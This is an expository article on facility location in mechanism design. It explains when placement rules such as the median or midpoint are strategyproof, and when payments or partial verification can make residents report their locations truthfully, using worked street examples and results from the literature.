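# Facility location with strategic agents: which placement rules need money or verification to be truthful

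## The planning problem and the terms it uses

Facility location with strategic agents is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economic theory that studies how to make joint decisions when people have private information and their own interests. A planner has to place one or more public facilities, such as a library or a bus stop, along a street. The planner asks the residents for their locations and chooses the sites from their answers. Every resident wants a facility close by, and one who understands how the planner will use the answers may do better by lying. The planner therefore needs a way of choosing sites that works well even though residents can lie.

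A resident's "location" is the place where she would most like the facility to be, which may be near her job or her children's school. Her street address is often public, but only she knows her preferred place for certain.

### Locations, reports and costs

The standard model treats the street as the real number line and puts n residents on it. Resident i has a true location xᵢ that only she knows. She sends the planner a report, which may be xᵢ or any other number. A *placement rule* (economists call it a social choice function) turns the list of reports into a site for each facility. A *mechanism* is a placement rule together with any payments, checks and penalties that the planner attaches to it.

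If there is one facility, at y, resident i's cost is her distance from it, |y − xᵢ|. If there are several, she uses the nearest, so her cost is her distance from that one. Her report can change where a facility is placed, but her cost is always measured from her true location.

Planners in this literature usually try to minimize one of two quantities. The *social cost* is the sum of all residents' distances to their nearest facility, and the *maximum cost* is the largest of these distances. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) compares a low social cost to the utilitarian's goal and a low maximum cost to the egalitarian's.

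### Street A: one facility, three residents

Street A has residents at 0, 2 and 10. Three natural rules lead to three different sites.

| Rule | Site | Distances of the residents at 0, 2 and 10 | Social cost | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 | 2, 0, 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Mean | 4 | 4, 2, 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Midpoint of the extremes | 5 | 5, 3, 5 | 13 | 5 |

The median minimizes the social cost. If the facility moves a little to the right of 2, two residents each travel farther by the same distance that one resident saves. The midpoint minimizes the maximum cost, because the outer residents live 10 apart and one of them must travel at least 5.

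Suppose the planner wants to minimise the worst-served resident's cost and announces the midpoint rule. If everyone reports truthfully, the resident at 10 walks 5. If she reports 20 instead, the planner puts the facility at 10, the midpoint of 0 and 20, and her cost falls to 0. The resident at 0 now travels 10, so the true maximum cost is twice what it had to be. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) show the same manipulation in *Approximate mechanism design without money*, with agents at 0 and 1 and the agent at 1 reporting 2.

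The resident at the right-hand end needs to know only that she lives there to gain from lying. If she exaggerates her position slightly, the facility moves toward her by half the exaggeration. The resident in the middle can also gain, since reporting −6 brings the midpoint to 2. Any resident can put the midpoint exactly where she wants it, whatever the other two report. Because the three want different locations, at least one of them can always gain by changing her report. The mean fails in the same way (a report of 28 from the resident at 10 brings it to 10). The median does not, because a resident can shift it only away from herself.

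### Truthful rules, and why planners look for them

A *profitable lie* is a false report that leaves a resident better off than the truth would, before any payment or penalty. A placement rule is *truthful* (the literature's usual word is strategyproof) if no resident ever has a profitable lie, whatever the others report. Write f(x) for the site that the rule f assigns to the list of reports x, and f(x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) for the site when resident i alone changes her report to x′ᵢ. For one facility, f is truthful if

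|f(x) − xᵢ| ≤ |f(x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − xᵢ|

for every list x, every resident i and every false report x′ᵢ. Where the mechanism includes payments or penalties, they count as part of the resident's cost on both sides.

The condition must hold for every possible list, so a rule fails if a resident can gain by lying on even one street. A stricter version, group strategyproofness, also requires that no group of residents can all gain by coordinating their reports. A looser version applies to rules that use chance. Such a rule is *truthful in expectation* if no resident can lower their average cost by lying, though a lie may still help them in some outcomes of the draw.

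The planner could hold rounds of voting or let the residents bargain or bid, but theorists concentrate on direct rules, under which each resident simply reports a location. They do so because of the revelation principle. Suppose some procedure gives every resident a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do. The planner can instead ask for her location, work out the strategy she would have followed, and play it on her behalf. The outcome is the same, and she gains nothing by lying, because the planner would then play the wrong strategy for her. A truthful direct rule can therefore achieve anything that the original procedure could. This is most useful in impossibility proofs, because showing that no truthful direct rule achieves a goal also shows that no procedure with such strategies does.

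Truthful rules also have a practical advantage, because a resident can ignore what her neighbours might report. If a rule rewards lying, her best report depends on what she expects theirs to be. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, objects to strategic voting on much the same grounds. He says that it is not transparent, that it depends closely on the other votes, and that the interaction of many strategic voters is complex. Relying on the revelation principle has its own problems, though. Lecturers at the University of Washington warn that people may dislike revealing what they know and sometimes cannot easily determine their own valuation. I expect both problems to be smaller for a point on a street than for an auction of many goods, where a bidder may have to put a value on every bundle.

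 Reporting a single number asks much less of anyone.

Truthful rules are often suboptimal, and the *approximation ratio* measures by how much. It is the largest value, over all profiles of locations, of the rule's cost divided by the lowest possible cost. A rule with a ratio of 1 is optimal on every street. On Street A, the median rule leaves somebody travelling 8 where 5 was possible, so its maximum cost is 1.6 times the optimum. If the middle resident moves from 2 to 0, the median also moves to 0, and the resident at 10 travels 10 where 5 was possible, which is twice the optimum. The median rule never does worse than this, because the median lies between the outermost residents. Nobody travels further than the distance between them, and even the best site leaves somebody travelling half that distance. The median's ratio for maximum cost is therefore 2. Since the ratio depends only on the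 worst street, a rule with a poor ratio may still do well on most streets.

### Street B: two facilities, four residents

Street B has two facilities to place and residents at 0, 0, 4 and 10. This time the planner wants the lowest social cost. The best pair of sites always divides the residents into a left group and a right group, with a facility at the median of each. The two residents at 0 belong together, which leaves two divisions worth comparing:

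- If the resident at 4 joins the left group, the facilities go to 0 and 10, and the social cost is 4.
- If she joins the resident at 10, one facility goes to 0 and the other somewhere between 4 and 10, and the social cost is 6.

The planner builds at 0 and 10, and the resident at 4 walks 4.

Now she reports 5.1. Based on the reports, the social cost is 5.1 if she stays in the left group and 4.9 if she is paired with the resident at 10, so the planner pairs them. Any site from 5.1 to 10 gives that pair the same total distance, and a planner who breaks ties to the left picks 5.1. The facilities are now at 0 and 5.1, so her distance falls from 4 to 1.1. The distance for the resident at 10 rises from 0 to 4.9, and the true social cost rises from 4 to 6.

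This lie takes more judgement than the one on Street A, because only reports between about 5 and 8 help, and she has to know where her neighbours are to find that range. A report of 4.9 would change nothing, and a report of 9 would bring a facility to 9, which is further from her than the one at 0. If the planner broke ties to the right, this particular lie would no longer work, but on the mirror-image street, with residents at 0, 6, 10 and 10, the resident at 6 could then report 4.9 and gain just as much.

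The best sites are easy to compute here, so the only difficulty is incentives. Within a fixed group, the median is as safe from manipulation as it was for one facility. But the agents' reports also determine who belongs to which group, and Procaccia and Tennenholtz attribute the difficulty to the planner having no truthful way to elicit that division.

### Why a street permits truthful rules at all

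The median rule works on Street A, but a famous theorem rules out anything like it for voting in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved the theorem independently, in work published in 1973 and 1975; the first proof is in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard 1973). Suppose that there are at least three alternatives, that each wins under some set of ballots, that voters may rank them in any order, and that chance plays no part. Then every truthful rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets her favourite. The theorem does not apply to the street because residents cannot have just any ranking. Someone who lives at 2, for example, will not prefer 10 to 5. Her preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that she has one favourite point and, of two points on the same side of it, prefers the nearer. The theorem needs the rankings that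 this excludes, and without them the median rule can be truthful without making anyone a dictator.

Measuring cost by distance assumes more than single-peakedness, since it also determines how a resident compares points on opposite sides of her favourite. With two facilities, single-peakedness in this form can no longer be used to obtain truthful rules. The outcome is a pair of sites, and a resident at 4 is equally happy with every pair that includes 4, so she has no single peak.

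### What payments and verification add

On both streets, someone can gain by lying under the rule that best serves the planner's aim. The planner can accept a truthful rule with a worse approximation ratio, or keep the preferred rule by reducing the gain from lying or limiting which lies are possible.

When the planner charges residents, each one minimises her distance plus her payment. Reporting 20 saves the resident at 10 on Street A five units of distance, so if that report also raises her bill by the equivalent of five units or more, she has no reason to send it. Procaccia and Tennenholtz give charges that make the midpoint rule truthful. Such schemes assume that distance and money can be measured on a common scale and that the planner is allowed to charge people. Schummer and Vohra (2011) note in *Mechanism Design without Money* that political decisions must often be made without payments,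 and that monetary compensation for organ donation is illegal.

Verification limits which lies residents can tell. Fotakis and Zampetakis, in *Truthfulness Flooded Domains and the Power of Verification for Mechanism Design*, model it by listing the reports that a resident at each true location can make. Verification is *partial* when the planner can detect or prevent some lies but not all. Suppose the planner can exclude every report more than 3 away from the truth. The resident at 10 can then report at most 13, which brings the midpoint to 6.5. She still gains 1.5 from lying, down from 5, so the midpoint rule is still not truthful. A planner can block nearly every lie and still fail to make a rule truthful if a profitable lie remains. Ferraioli, Serafino and Ventre, in *What to Verify for Optimal Truthful Mechanisms without Money*, therefore look for a minimal set of lies to block in facility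 location.

### Where the problem came from, and what else it models

The theory began in 1948, when the economist Duncan Black studied majority votes in committees over options arranged on a line. He found that, with single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite defeats every rival. On Street A, site 2 beats site 5 by two votes to one. According to *One-dimensional mechanism design* (Moulin, 2017), Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson noted in 1961 that choosing the median also gives voters no reason to lie. They conjectured that no voting rule has this property under general preferences, which Gibbard and Satterthwaite later proved. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) then described a family of truthful rules for the line, each of which takes the median after adding some fixed ballots to the real ones.

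Economists in this tradition mostly asked yes-or-no questions about a rule, such as whether some other outcome would make one person better off and no one worse off. Computer scientists measured how far a rule fell short of the optimum, but they usually allowed payments, and often accepted the shortfall because the optimum was too hard to compute. Procaccia and Tennenholtz combined the two approaches, using the approximation ratio to measure how far a planner falls short of the optimum when the rule must be truthful without money. Later researchers have extended the problem to street networks and to facilities that residents want far away, such as waste plants.

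The problem extends beyond locations on a street to any quantity for which people have a favourite value and like other values less the further they are from it. Procaccia and Tennenholtz suggest a national income tax rate between 0% and 50%, which can also represent a position on the political spectrum, and Chan and colleagues mention the temperature of a classroom. A council that sets a budget faces the same problem. If it chooses the midpoint between the highest and lowest proposals, a councillor who wants to spend 10 million has an incentive to ask for 20 million.

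## How to tell whether a placement rule needs money, verification or neither

A planner who likes the midpoint rule but knows that residents will exploit it can charge them for their reports or verify the reports. Both remedies take work to design, and for some rules one or both cannot succeed. Before designing either, the planner can find out which are possible by drawing a graph of the lies one resident could tell and adding up how much she would gain or lose from each.

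### Drawing the graph

Pick one resident and hold everyone else's report fixed. The site now depends only on what she reports, so write f(t) for the site when she reports t. Draw a point for every location where she might live. From each point t, draw an arrow to every other point b. The arrow stands for the lie of reporting b while living at t, and its weight is

w(t, b) = |t − f(b)| − |t − f(t)|.

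The weight is her distance from the facility if she lies minus her distance if she tells the truth. A negative weight means that lying brings the facility closer to her. If there are several facilities, each distance is to the nearest one, and if the rule uses chance, each distance is an average.

The result is the *deviation graph*. Ferraioli and colleagues, who call it the declaration graph, use the same weights for facility location. On Street A, the neighbours are still at 0 and 2, and the third resident lives at 10. Under the midpoint rule she gains 5 by reporting 20, so the arrow from 10 to 20 has weight |10 − 10| − |10 − 5| = −5. If she lived at 20 and reported 10, she would be 15 from the facility instead of 10, so the arrow from 20 to 10 has weight +5.

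The table shows the arrows between two locations under four rules. The median and midpoint rules come from Street A, with the neighbours at 0 and 2. The other two are artificial rules for a resident who can live only at 0 or 1.

| Rule | Site for each report | Arrow to the right | Arrow to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | f(1) = 1, f(10) = 2 | 1 to 10: +1 | 10 to 1: +1 |
| Midpoint | f(10) = 5, f(20) = 10 | 10 to 20: −5 | 20 to 10: +5 |
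| Crossing rule | f(0) = 3, f(1) = 0.5 | 0 to 1: −2.5 | 1 to 0: +1.5 |
| Swap rule | f(0) = 1, f(1) = 0 | 0 to 1: −1 | 1 to 0: −1 |

Each resident has a separate graph for every list of reports the others might send. A rule passes a test only if all of its graphs pass.

### Rules with no negative arrow

If no graph contains a negative arrow, no agent can gain by lying, so the rule is truthful without money or verification. This only restates the definition of truthfulness, but in a form that a planner can check arrow by arrow.

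The median passes. With neighbours at 0 and 2, it puts the facility at the resident's own report if that lies between 0 and 2, and otherwise at the neighbour nearer to that report. An honest report therefore puts the facility at the closest point to her between 0 and 2. Since no report can move it outside that range, lying cannot bring it nearer to her. The same argument works for any odd number of residents, with the other residents' two middle reports replacing 0 and 2.

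Checking every arrow by hand soon becomes impractical. With three residents and ten possible locations, each resident has 100 graphs of 90 arrows, for a total of 27,000 arrows. On a continuous street, the number is infinite. A proof like the one for the median makes it unnecessary to check each arrow. When no such proof is known, a computer can sometimes help. For one facility on a continuous street network, *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs* (2026) describes a check that either certifies a rule as truthful over the whole network or returns locations where it fails.

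### Rules that payments can repair

Suppose the planner charges the resident p(b) when she reports b. The charge can depend on the neighbours' reports, which stay fixed within one graph, but it cannot depend on her true location. Honesty is best for her at every location if

|t − f(t)| + p(t) ≤ |t − f(b)| + p(b)

for every t and b, or equivalently if p(t) − p(b) ≤ w(t, b). Each arrow thus limits how far the charge at its tail can exceed the charge at its head.

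Under the midpoint rule, the arrow of −5 means that a report of 20 must cost at least 5 more than a report of 10, or the resident at 10 would still report 20. The arrow of +5 means that it must cost at most 5 more, or a resident at 20 would report 10. A difference of exactly 5 satisfies both conditions.

The crossing rule leaves no such room. To keep a resident at 0 honest, the planner needs

3 + p(0) ≤ 0.5 + p(1), so p(1) − p(0) ≥ 2.5.

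To keep a resident at 1 honest, the planner needs

0.5 + p(1) ≤ 2 + p(0), so p(1) − p(0) ≤ 1.5.

No pair of charges satisfies both inequalities. If the charge for reporting 1 is high enough to deter the resident at 0 from lying, the resident at 1 would rather report 0.

The conflict appears in the graph as a cycle with negative total weight, here −2.5 + 1.5 = −1. A negative cycle of any length rules payments out. Each arrow in the cycle gives an inequality p(t) − p(b) ≤ w(t, b). When we add these inequalities, each charge appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left side is zero and the right side is the cycle's total weight. If that weight is negative, the inequalities cannot all hold.

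The converse also holds. Jean-Charles Rochet proved in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987) that suitable payments exist whenever there is no negative cycle, a condition called *cycle monotonicity*. In *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* (2024), Rochet points out that the theorem's only assumption about preferences is that money enters them additively, as it does here. The theorem also holds for infinitely many locations.

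A short proof builds the charges from the graph. In *Mechanism Design*, Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues credit the method to Rakesh Vohra. The planner picks any location r as a reference point and sets the charge p(t) to the lowest total weight of any route along the arrows from t to r. One such route steps to b first and then follows the best route from b, so p(t) is at most w(t, b) + p(b), which is the inequality the planner needs. A lowest value exists because the graph has no negative cycles. Adding the arrow from r back to t turns any route from t to r into a cycle, and since that cycle's weight can't be negative, the route must weigh at least −w(r, t).

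A cycle is negative when the total distance from its locations to their sites would fall if each location received the site meant for the next one. Under the crossing rule, the two locations are 3 and 0.5 from their own sites, or 3.5 in all. If the planner exchanged the sites, the distances would be 0.5 and 2, or 2.5 in all. Rochet's condition therefore excludes any rule under which passing the sites round a cycle of locations would shorten the total distance.

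A rule that minimizes the social cost always passes this test, with any number of facilities. Let C(y) be the neighbours' total distance when the facilities are at y. Since f(t) minimizes the sum of the resident's distance and C, switching to f(b) cannot lower that sum, so w(t, b) ≥ C(f(t)) − C(f(b)). The right-hand sides cancel around a cycle, so its total weight is at least zero. On Street B, the resident at 4 gained 2.9 by reporting 5.1, so the arrow from 4 to 5.1 has weight −2.9. Someone who truly lived at 5.1 and reported 4 would be 4.9 from the nearest facility instead of 0, so the return arrow has weight +4.9 and the cycle has weight +2. Payments can therefore make the rule that failed there truthful.

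### A simpler condition for one facility on a line

For one facility on a line, payments can make a rule truthful if the facility never moves left when a resident moves her report to the right and the others keep theirs. The planner can check this condition instead of adding up every cycle of an infinite graph.

To see why, take any cycle and list the locations it visits and the sites that belong to them. The cycle's weight cannot be negative if pairing each location with its own site gives the lowest possible total distance. Choose a point s on the street, and suppose that L of the locations and S of the sites lie to its left. In any pairing, at least |L − S| journeys must cross s, because at least that many locations or sites on the left have no partner there. If the facility never moves left as the report moves right, the leftmost location has the leftmost site, the next location has the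 next site, and so on, so exactly |L − S| journeys cross s. This is true at every point, and the total distance is the number of crossings added up along the street. No other pairing can therefore have a lower total, so the cycle's weight is zero or more.

The midpoint, mean and median all pass because raising one report never lowers any of them. The crossing rule fails because the journeys from 0 to 3 and from 1 to 0.5 cover the stretch of street between 0.5 and 1 in opposite directions.

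Payments can still make a rule truthful even if it sometimes moves the facility the wrong way. Let f(0) = 10 and f(1) = 5. The arrow from 0 to 1 has weight −5 and the arrow from 1 to 0 has weight +5, so charging 5 more for a report of 1 makes the rule truthful. Both locations are to the left of both sites, so a resident at either one is exactly 5 closer to the facility when it is at 5 instead of 10. The extra charge offsets this benefit for both residents, so it does not matter for incentives which of them gets the nearer site.

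In standard models in economics, the corresponding condition is both necessary and sufficient. These models usually assume *single crossing*, which for a street would mean that the further right a resident lives, the more she gains when the facility moves right. Distance satisfies this only in a weak form. Residents further right never gain less, but all residents to the left of both the old and new sites gain the same amount, as do all residents to the right of both. Babaioff, Dobzinski and Ron (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Mechanism Design in Single-Crossing Settings*, use the weak form, so they say that monotone rules are the implementable ones "up to tie breaking".

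A simple test exists even when residents' costs don't follow distance. *Implementation in multidimensional domains with ordinal restrictions*, by Mishra, Pramanik and Roy, shows that for single-peaked preferences in general, a deterministic rule passes Rochet's test whenever no cycle of two arrows is negative.

With two facilities, checking pairs of locations can miss a problem. Suppose a resident may live at 0, 10 or 20, and consider this *rotating rule*:

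| Report | Sites | Her distance if honest | Lie that brings a facility to her door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 20 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 and 11 | 1 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 and 21 | 1 | 0 |

The arrows from 0 to 10, from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 0 represent the profitable lies, and each has weight −1. The arrows in the opposite direction have weights of +8 or +9, so every cycle of two arrows has positive weight. But the three profitable lies form a cycle of weight −3. To deter these lies, a report of 10 would have to cost at least 1 more than a report of 0, a report of 20 at least 1 more than a report of 10, and a report of 0 at least 1 more than a report of 20, which is impossible.

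### Rules that one-sided checks can repair

Verification removes arrows from the graph, and the rule is truthful once no negative arrow remains. Blocking every lie would make any rule truthful, but a planner who can do that already knows where everyone lives and doesn't need reports. The interesting cases are those where the planner can block only some lies.

Fotakis and Zampetakis study *asymmetric verification*, under which, for any two locations, an agent at exactly one of them can falsely report the other, and the possible lies form no cycle. For example, residents might be able to report a place west of their own but never one to the east. In scheduling, a machine may be able to understate its speed by working more slowly, but it cannot overstate its speed because it cannot work faster than it is able to.

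They prove in Theorem 8 that some asymmetric verification makes a rule truthful if and only if the graph has no cycle made only of negative arrows. They call such a cycle "a cycle of profitable deviations" in the abstract of the journal version.

If there is no such cycle, the planner can order the locations (not necessarily as they lie on the street) so that every negative arrow points from an earlier location to a later one. The planner then blocks every lie that points from earlier to later. This removes all the profitable lies and leaves exactly one lie for each pair of locations. The remaining lies all point from later to earlier, so they cannot form a cycle. With infinitely many locations, the order still exists by a standard theorem on extending partial orders.

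For the other direction, suppose that some asymmetric verification makes the rule truthful. The lies it allows form no cycle, so we can order the locations so that every allowed lie points from a later location to an earlier one. The verification must block every profitable lie, and the blocked lies all point from earlier to later. A chain of profitable lies therefore never returns to its starting location, so the profitable lies form no cycle.

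The crossing rule passes this test. It has one negative arrow, and if the planner prevents a resident at 0 from reporting 1, the only remaining lie is from 1 to 0, which would leave the liar 1.5 worse off. The swap rule fails because a resident at either location would gain 1 by claiming the other, and asymmetric verification leaves one of those lies open. The rotating rule also fails. Only one lie between any two locations is profitable, so the planner could block all three profitable lies, but the three remaining lies would then form a cycle in the opposite direction, which the definition does not allow.

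How much this last restriction matters depends on what the planner can enforce. Blocking the three profitable lies would make the rotating rule truthful, whether or not the result counts as asymmetric. The restriction fits settings where verification comes from a natural ranking, such as speed or distance, and people can misreport in only one direction.

Fotakis and Zampetakis consider rules with a cycle of profitable lies hardly natural. For two locations, their reason is that exchanging the sites the rule chooses would make the resident better off at both. Under the swap rule, the exchange would reduce her distance from 1 to 0 at either location. Her neighbours might be worse off in one case, but they stay where they are, so their total distance over both cases does not change. A planner who cares about the social cost therefore has little reason to want the swap rule. The argument is weaker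 for a planner who cares about the maximum cost, since the exchange can lengthen the worst-served neighbour's journey in one case without a compensating reduction in the other.

### Why verification reaches further than money

If payments can make a rule truthful, some asymmetric verification can too. By Rochet's theorem, the rule's graph has no cycle with a negative total, so it has no cycle made only of negative arrows. By Theorem 8, this is enough for such a verification to exist.

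The planner can even read off the lies to block from the charges. Block every lie that would raise the resident's bill. If a lie from t to b remains, then p(b) ≤ p(t), and since the payments made the rule truthful,

|t − f(t)| + p(t) ≤ |t − f(b)| + p(b) ≤ |t − f(b)| + p(t).

Subtracting p(t) from both ends shows that the lie brings the facility no nearer to her, so she has no reason to tell it even when the planner collects no money. For the midpoint rule, a report of 20 has to cost 5 more than a report of 10, so this method blocks the lie from 10 to 20 and allows the lie from 20 to 10. If two reports carry the same charge, neither lie between them brings the facility nearer to the agent, and the planner can block either one.

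The converse fails because blocking one lie makes the crossing rule truthful, but no payments can. With only two possible locations, payments need the two arrow weights to add up to zero or more, while asymmetric verification needs just one of them to be zero or more. The size of each gain matters for payments because they have to deter the lie in one direction without encouraging the lie in the other, whereas verification can block a lie however much the resident would gain from it.

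A planner who has both tools can do more than with either alone. Under the swap rule, suppose the planner prevents a resident at 0 from reporting 1, and charges 1 more for reporting 0 than for reporting 1. The only lie left is for a resident at 1 to report 0, which saves her one unit of distance but costs her one unit of money. If there are finitely many locations, any asymmetric verification can implement any rule when combined with suitable payments. The allowed lies form no cycle, so the planner can set the charges one location at a time, starting with the location that nobody elsewhere can report. Each new charge only has to deter the residents who can falsely report that location, and their own charges are already set. With infinitely many locations this procedure can fail, because at some step there may be no largest charge to take.

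### Limits of the comparison

Theorem 8 guarantees that a suitable set of checks exists for each graph, but the planner may need a different set for each one. For the midpoint rule, Fotakis and Zampetakis allow a resident to report any place no further from the midpoint of the others' reports than her true location. On Street A, the neighbours at 0 and 2 have their midpoint at 1, so the resident at 10 can report anything from −8 to 10. If her neighbours lived at 20 and 30 instead, she could report anything from 10 to 40. The planner must therefore stop her from falsely reporting 20 on Street A, but could safely allow the same report on the other street.

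A fixed list of checks prevents every profitable lie only if it blocks all lies. Exaggerating to the right benefits a resident whose neighbours all live far enough to the left, so every lie to the right is profitable on some street, and by the same reasoning every lie to the left is profitable on another. In the general case described in *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo, 2018), the least verification that can replace payments blocks exactly the profitable lies, and a planner who wants one set of checks for many possible lists of reports can leave a lie unblocked only if it is unprofitable for all of them. Charges also depend on what the neighbours report, but the planner can calculate them from the reports alone, while checks require evidence about where the resident really lives.

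The planner may not have that evidence. To enforce the single check that repairs the crossing rule, the planner must be able to tell whether a report of 1 came from someone at 0. Ferraioli and colleagues stress that a planner who sees only the report can't skip checking people who had nothing to gain by lying. The planner must also be able to penalize detected lies. For simplicity, the researchers assume an infinite fine, and they mention lost prestige and exclusion from future decisions as alternatives. A planner who turned to verification because charging residents was forbidden may find that fining them is forbidden too, and excluding people from a bus stop is hard. Where nobody can enforce the checks, Ferraioli and colleagues say their positive results should be read as negative ones.

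The tests also assume that the planner wants honest reports. Without verification, this assumption doesn't limit what the planner can achieve, because of the revelation principle. But Caragiannis and colleagues recall that the principle can fail when some lies are impossible. Their example, which goes back to Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont, can be adapted to a street. Suppose a resident may live at 6, 7 or 8, and the planner wants the facility at 0 if she lives at 6 and at 10 otherwise. Her only possible lie is to overstate her location by 1, up to a maximum of 8. The planner's rule is not truthful under these checks, because a resident at 6 would report 7 and have the facility 4 away instead of 6.

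The planner can still get the desired result by announcing a stricter rule that puts the facility at 10 only for a report of 8. A resident at 7 then reports 8 and gets the site the planner intended for her, while a resident at 6 can report at most 7 and gets the facility at 0. Such arrangements are hard to find in general. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that when payments are available, finding the cheapest arrangement is NP-hard, even if there are only two possible outcomes and an agent at any given location has at most two possible lies.

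## Placing one facility with neither money nor verification

A planner who can neither charge residents nor check their reports must use a rule whose deviation graphs contain no negative arrow. Theorists know all such rules for one facility on a street. The median, one of these rules, always gives the lowest possible social cost. None of the rules gives a strong guarantee on maximum cost. To do better, the planner needs something extra, such as a lottery, a site off the street or a good guess about where the facility belongs.

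### The median

Under the median rule, the planner sorts the reports and builds at the middle one. If the number of residents is even, there are two middle reports, and the planner must decide in advance whether to use the left or right one. Building halfway between them would not be truthful, since for two residents that is the midpoint rule.

The median minimizes the social cost on every street. The residents can be paired from the outside in, the leftmost with the rightmost, the second from the left with the second from the right, and so on. Wherever the facility goes, the two residents in a pair together travel at least the distance between them, and exactly that distance if the facility is between them. The median lies between the members of every pair, so it minimizes every pair's total. If the number of residents is odd, the unpaired resident in the middle is at the median and doesn't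 travel. On Street A, the median is 2, so the residents at 0 and 10 travel a total of 10 and the resident at 2 doesn't travel.

The median also resists manipulation by groups. Suppose some residents coordinate their reports and move the facility to the right of the true median, m. This can happen only if someone who lives at m or to its left reports a location to the right of m, and the facility is now further from her than before. The same argument in reverse covers moves to the left, so any group that shifts the median includes someone who loses by it. The argument also applies to a group of one, so no resident can gain by lying alone.

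Procaccia and Tennenholtz consider this protection enough, because without money nobody can compensate a member who does not gain. But a planner who cannot charge residents may be unable to stop them from paying each other. Suppose residents are at 0, 0, 2, 10 and 10. If the resident at 2 reported 10, the two at 10 would save a total of 16 and she would lose 8, so they could pay her 10 and all three would be better off.

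The same proof shows that placing the facility at the leftmost report, the second from the left, or the report at any other fixed rank is also truthful, though these rules no longer minimize the social cost.

### Phantom reports

The family of rules Moulin described in 1980 gives the planner many more truthful options. Its fixed ballots are also called *phantom reports*. They never change, so they can be treated like reports from residents who never lie, and the proof above still holds.

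Moulin also proved that when n residents may have any single-peaked preferences, every truthful rule that uses only their favourite points and treats them all alike chooses the median of their n reports and n + 1 phantoms. Street A has three residents, so it has four phantoms. In the table, "far left" and "far right" mean beyond any place where a resident could live.

| Phantom reports | Site on Street A | The rule in words |
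|---|---|---|
| Two far left, two far right | 2 | Median |
| Three far left, one far right | 0 | Leftmost report |
| One far left, two at 5, one far right | 5 | Build at 5 if it lies between the outermost reports, otherwise at the outermost report nearer to 5 |
| Four at 6 | 6 | Always build at 6 |

There are no others, because a truthful rule must give each resident the site she likes best among those she could bring about while her neighbours' reports stay fixed. Otherwise she would send whatever report leads to that site. If she could get 2 or 8 but nothing in between, and she lived at 4, she might prefer either one, because single-peakedness does not settle how she compares points on opposite sides of her favourite. A planner who knows only that she lives at 4 could not tell which to give her. The sites she can bring about must therefore form an unbroken stretch of street, and the rule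 gives her the point of that stretch nearest to her report, which is the median of her report and the two ends. With one resident, the two ends are the two phantoms. With more residents, the ends depend on the neighbours' reports, in the way Moulin's formula describes.

If the planner may treat residents differently, each group S of residents gets its own fixed ballot p(S), which is never to the right of the ballot of a smaller group inside S. For each group, the planner finds the rightmost point among p(S) and the reports of S, then builds at the leftmost of these points. The ballots measure power, because if all members of S report p(S) or something to its left, the facility cannot end up to the right of p(S). A dictatorship is the case in which the ballot is at the far left for every group containing the dictator and at the far right for every other group.

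### Rules that jump

In facility location, cost is distance, so a resident at 4 prefers 2 to 8. A gap in her list of sites is then harmless, so more rules are truthful than Moulin's theorem allows. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011) found all of them in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*. Each starts from a rule in Moulin's family and cuts gaps out of the street, none containing a fixed ballot. If the original rule would build inside a gap, the new rule builds at the gap's nearer end.

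The planner has to switch from one end of the gap to the other exactly halfway across. Suppose the gap runs from 2 to 8 but the planner switches at 4 instead of 5. A resident at 4.5 whose report decides the location would get the facility at 8, which is 3.5 away. By reporting 3.9, she gets it at 2, which is 2.5 away. If the original rule lands on the halfway point, the planner may choose either end, provided moving a report to the right never moves the facility to the left.

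These rules are useful when the planner can build only in certain places. If the only two vacant lots on Street A are at 0 and 10, the planner can take the median and build on the lot nearer to it, which here is the one at 0. This amounts to a majority vote between the lots.

A planner who can build anywhere has no reason to use a truthful rule that jumps. If everybody lives at the same spot, the lowest possible cost is zero, so a rule that builds anywhere else has an infinite approximation ratio. A rule with a finite ratio must therefore build at any spot all the residents agree on, and Massó and Moreno de Barreda recall an earlier result that truthful rules that do this never jump.

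### Street networks

The median is also truthful on a network of streets that has no loops, which mathematicians call a tree. Suppose three streets meet at a crossroads, and one resident lives on each, at distance 4 from the crossroads. The median is the crossroads, because no single street leading away from it contains more than half of the residents. None of the three can move it up her own street by misreporting, since she is only one of three. *Strategy-proof Location on a Network* (Schummer and Vohra, 2001) describes all the truthful rules on trees under which every point is chosen for some list of reports. Along any one path, such a rule works like one of Moulin's, and the rules for two paths that share a stretch of street must be consistent there.

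This does not hold on a loop. Schummer and Vohra give the example of people who must agree on a time of day, which is a point on a clock face. Suppose three people prefer 12:00, 2:30 and 7:00, and the planner chooses the time with the lowest total distance around the dial, which is 2:30, at 7 hours. If the person who prefers 12:00 reports 11:00 instead, the planner chooses 11:00, because its total is 7.5 hours, against 8 for 2:30 and 8.5 for 7:00. The meeting is now one hour from her preferred time instead of two and a half.

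Schummer and Vohra prove that on a single loop, every truthful rule that can put the facility at any point is a dictatorship, so a cleverer rule can avoid the problem only by giving one person all the power. Their proof starts with short arcs, where the rule must work as it would on a street, with a fixed ballot for each group of people. Neighbouring arcs overlap, and the ballots must agree on the overlap. By following the arcs all the way round, they show that no ballot can lie strictly between the ends of an arc. A group that can pull the site to the clockwise end of one arc can therefore do the same on every arc. They then show that the site is always somebody's reported location, and finally that it is always the same person's.

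On networks with both loops and dead ends, a truthful rule must give one resident some control over the location, but not always full control. For example, on a ring road with one street leading off it, the planner can build at the point of the ring nearest to resident 1 if anybody lives on the ring, and otherwise at the home of whoever lives closest to the ring. This rule is truthful, and resident 1 is a dictator only when somebody lives on the ring. In general, the facility must be at one particular resident's home whenever she lives on a loop or between loops. When she lives elsewhere, it must be somewhere on the way from her home to the loops.

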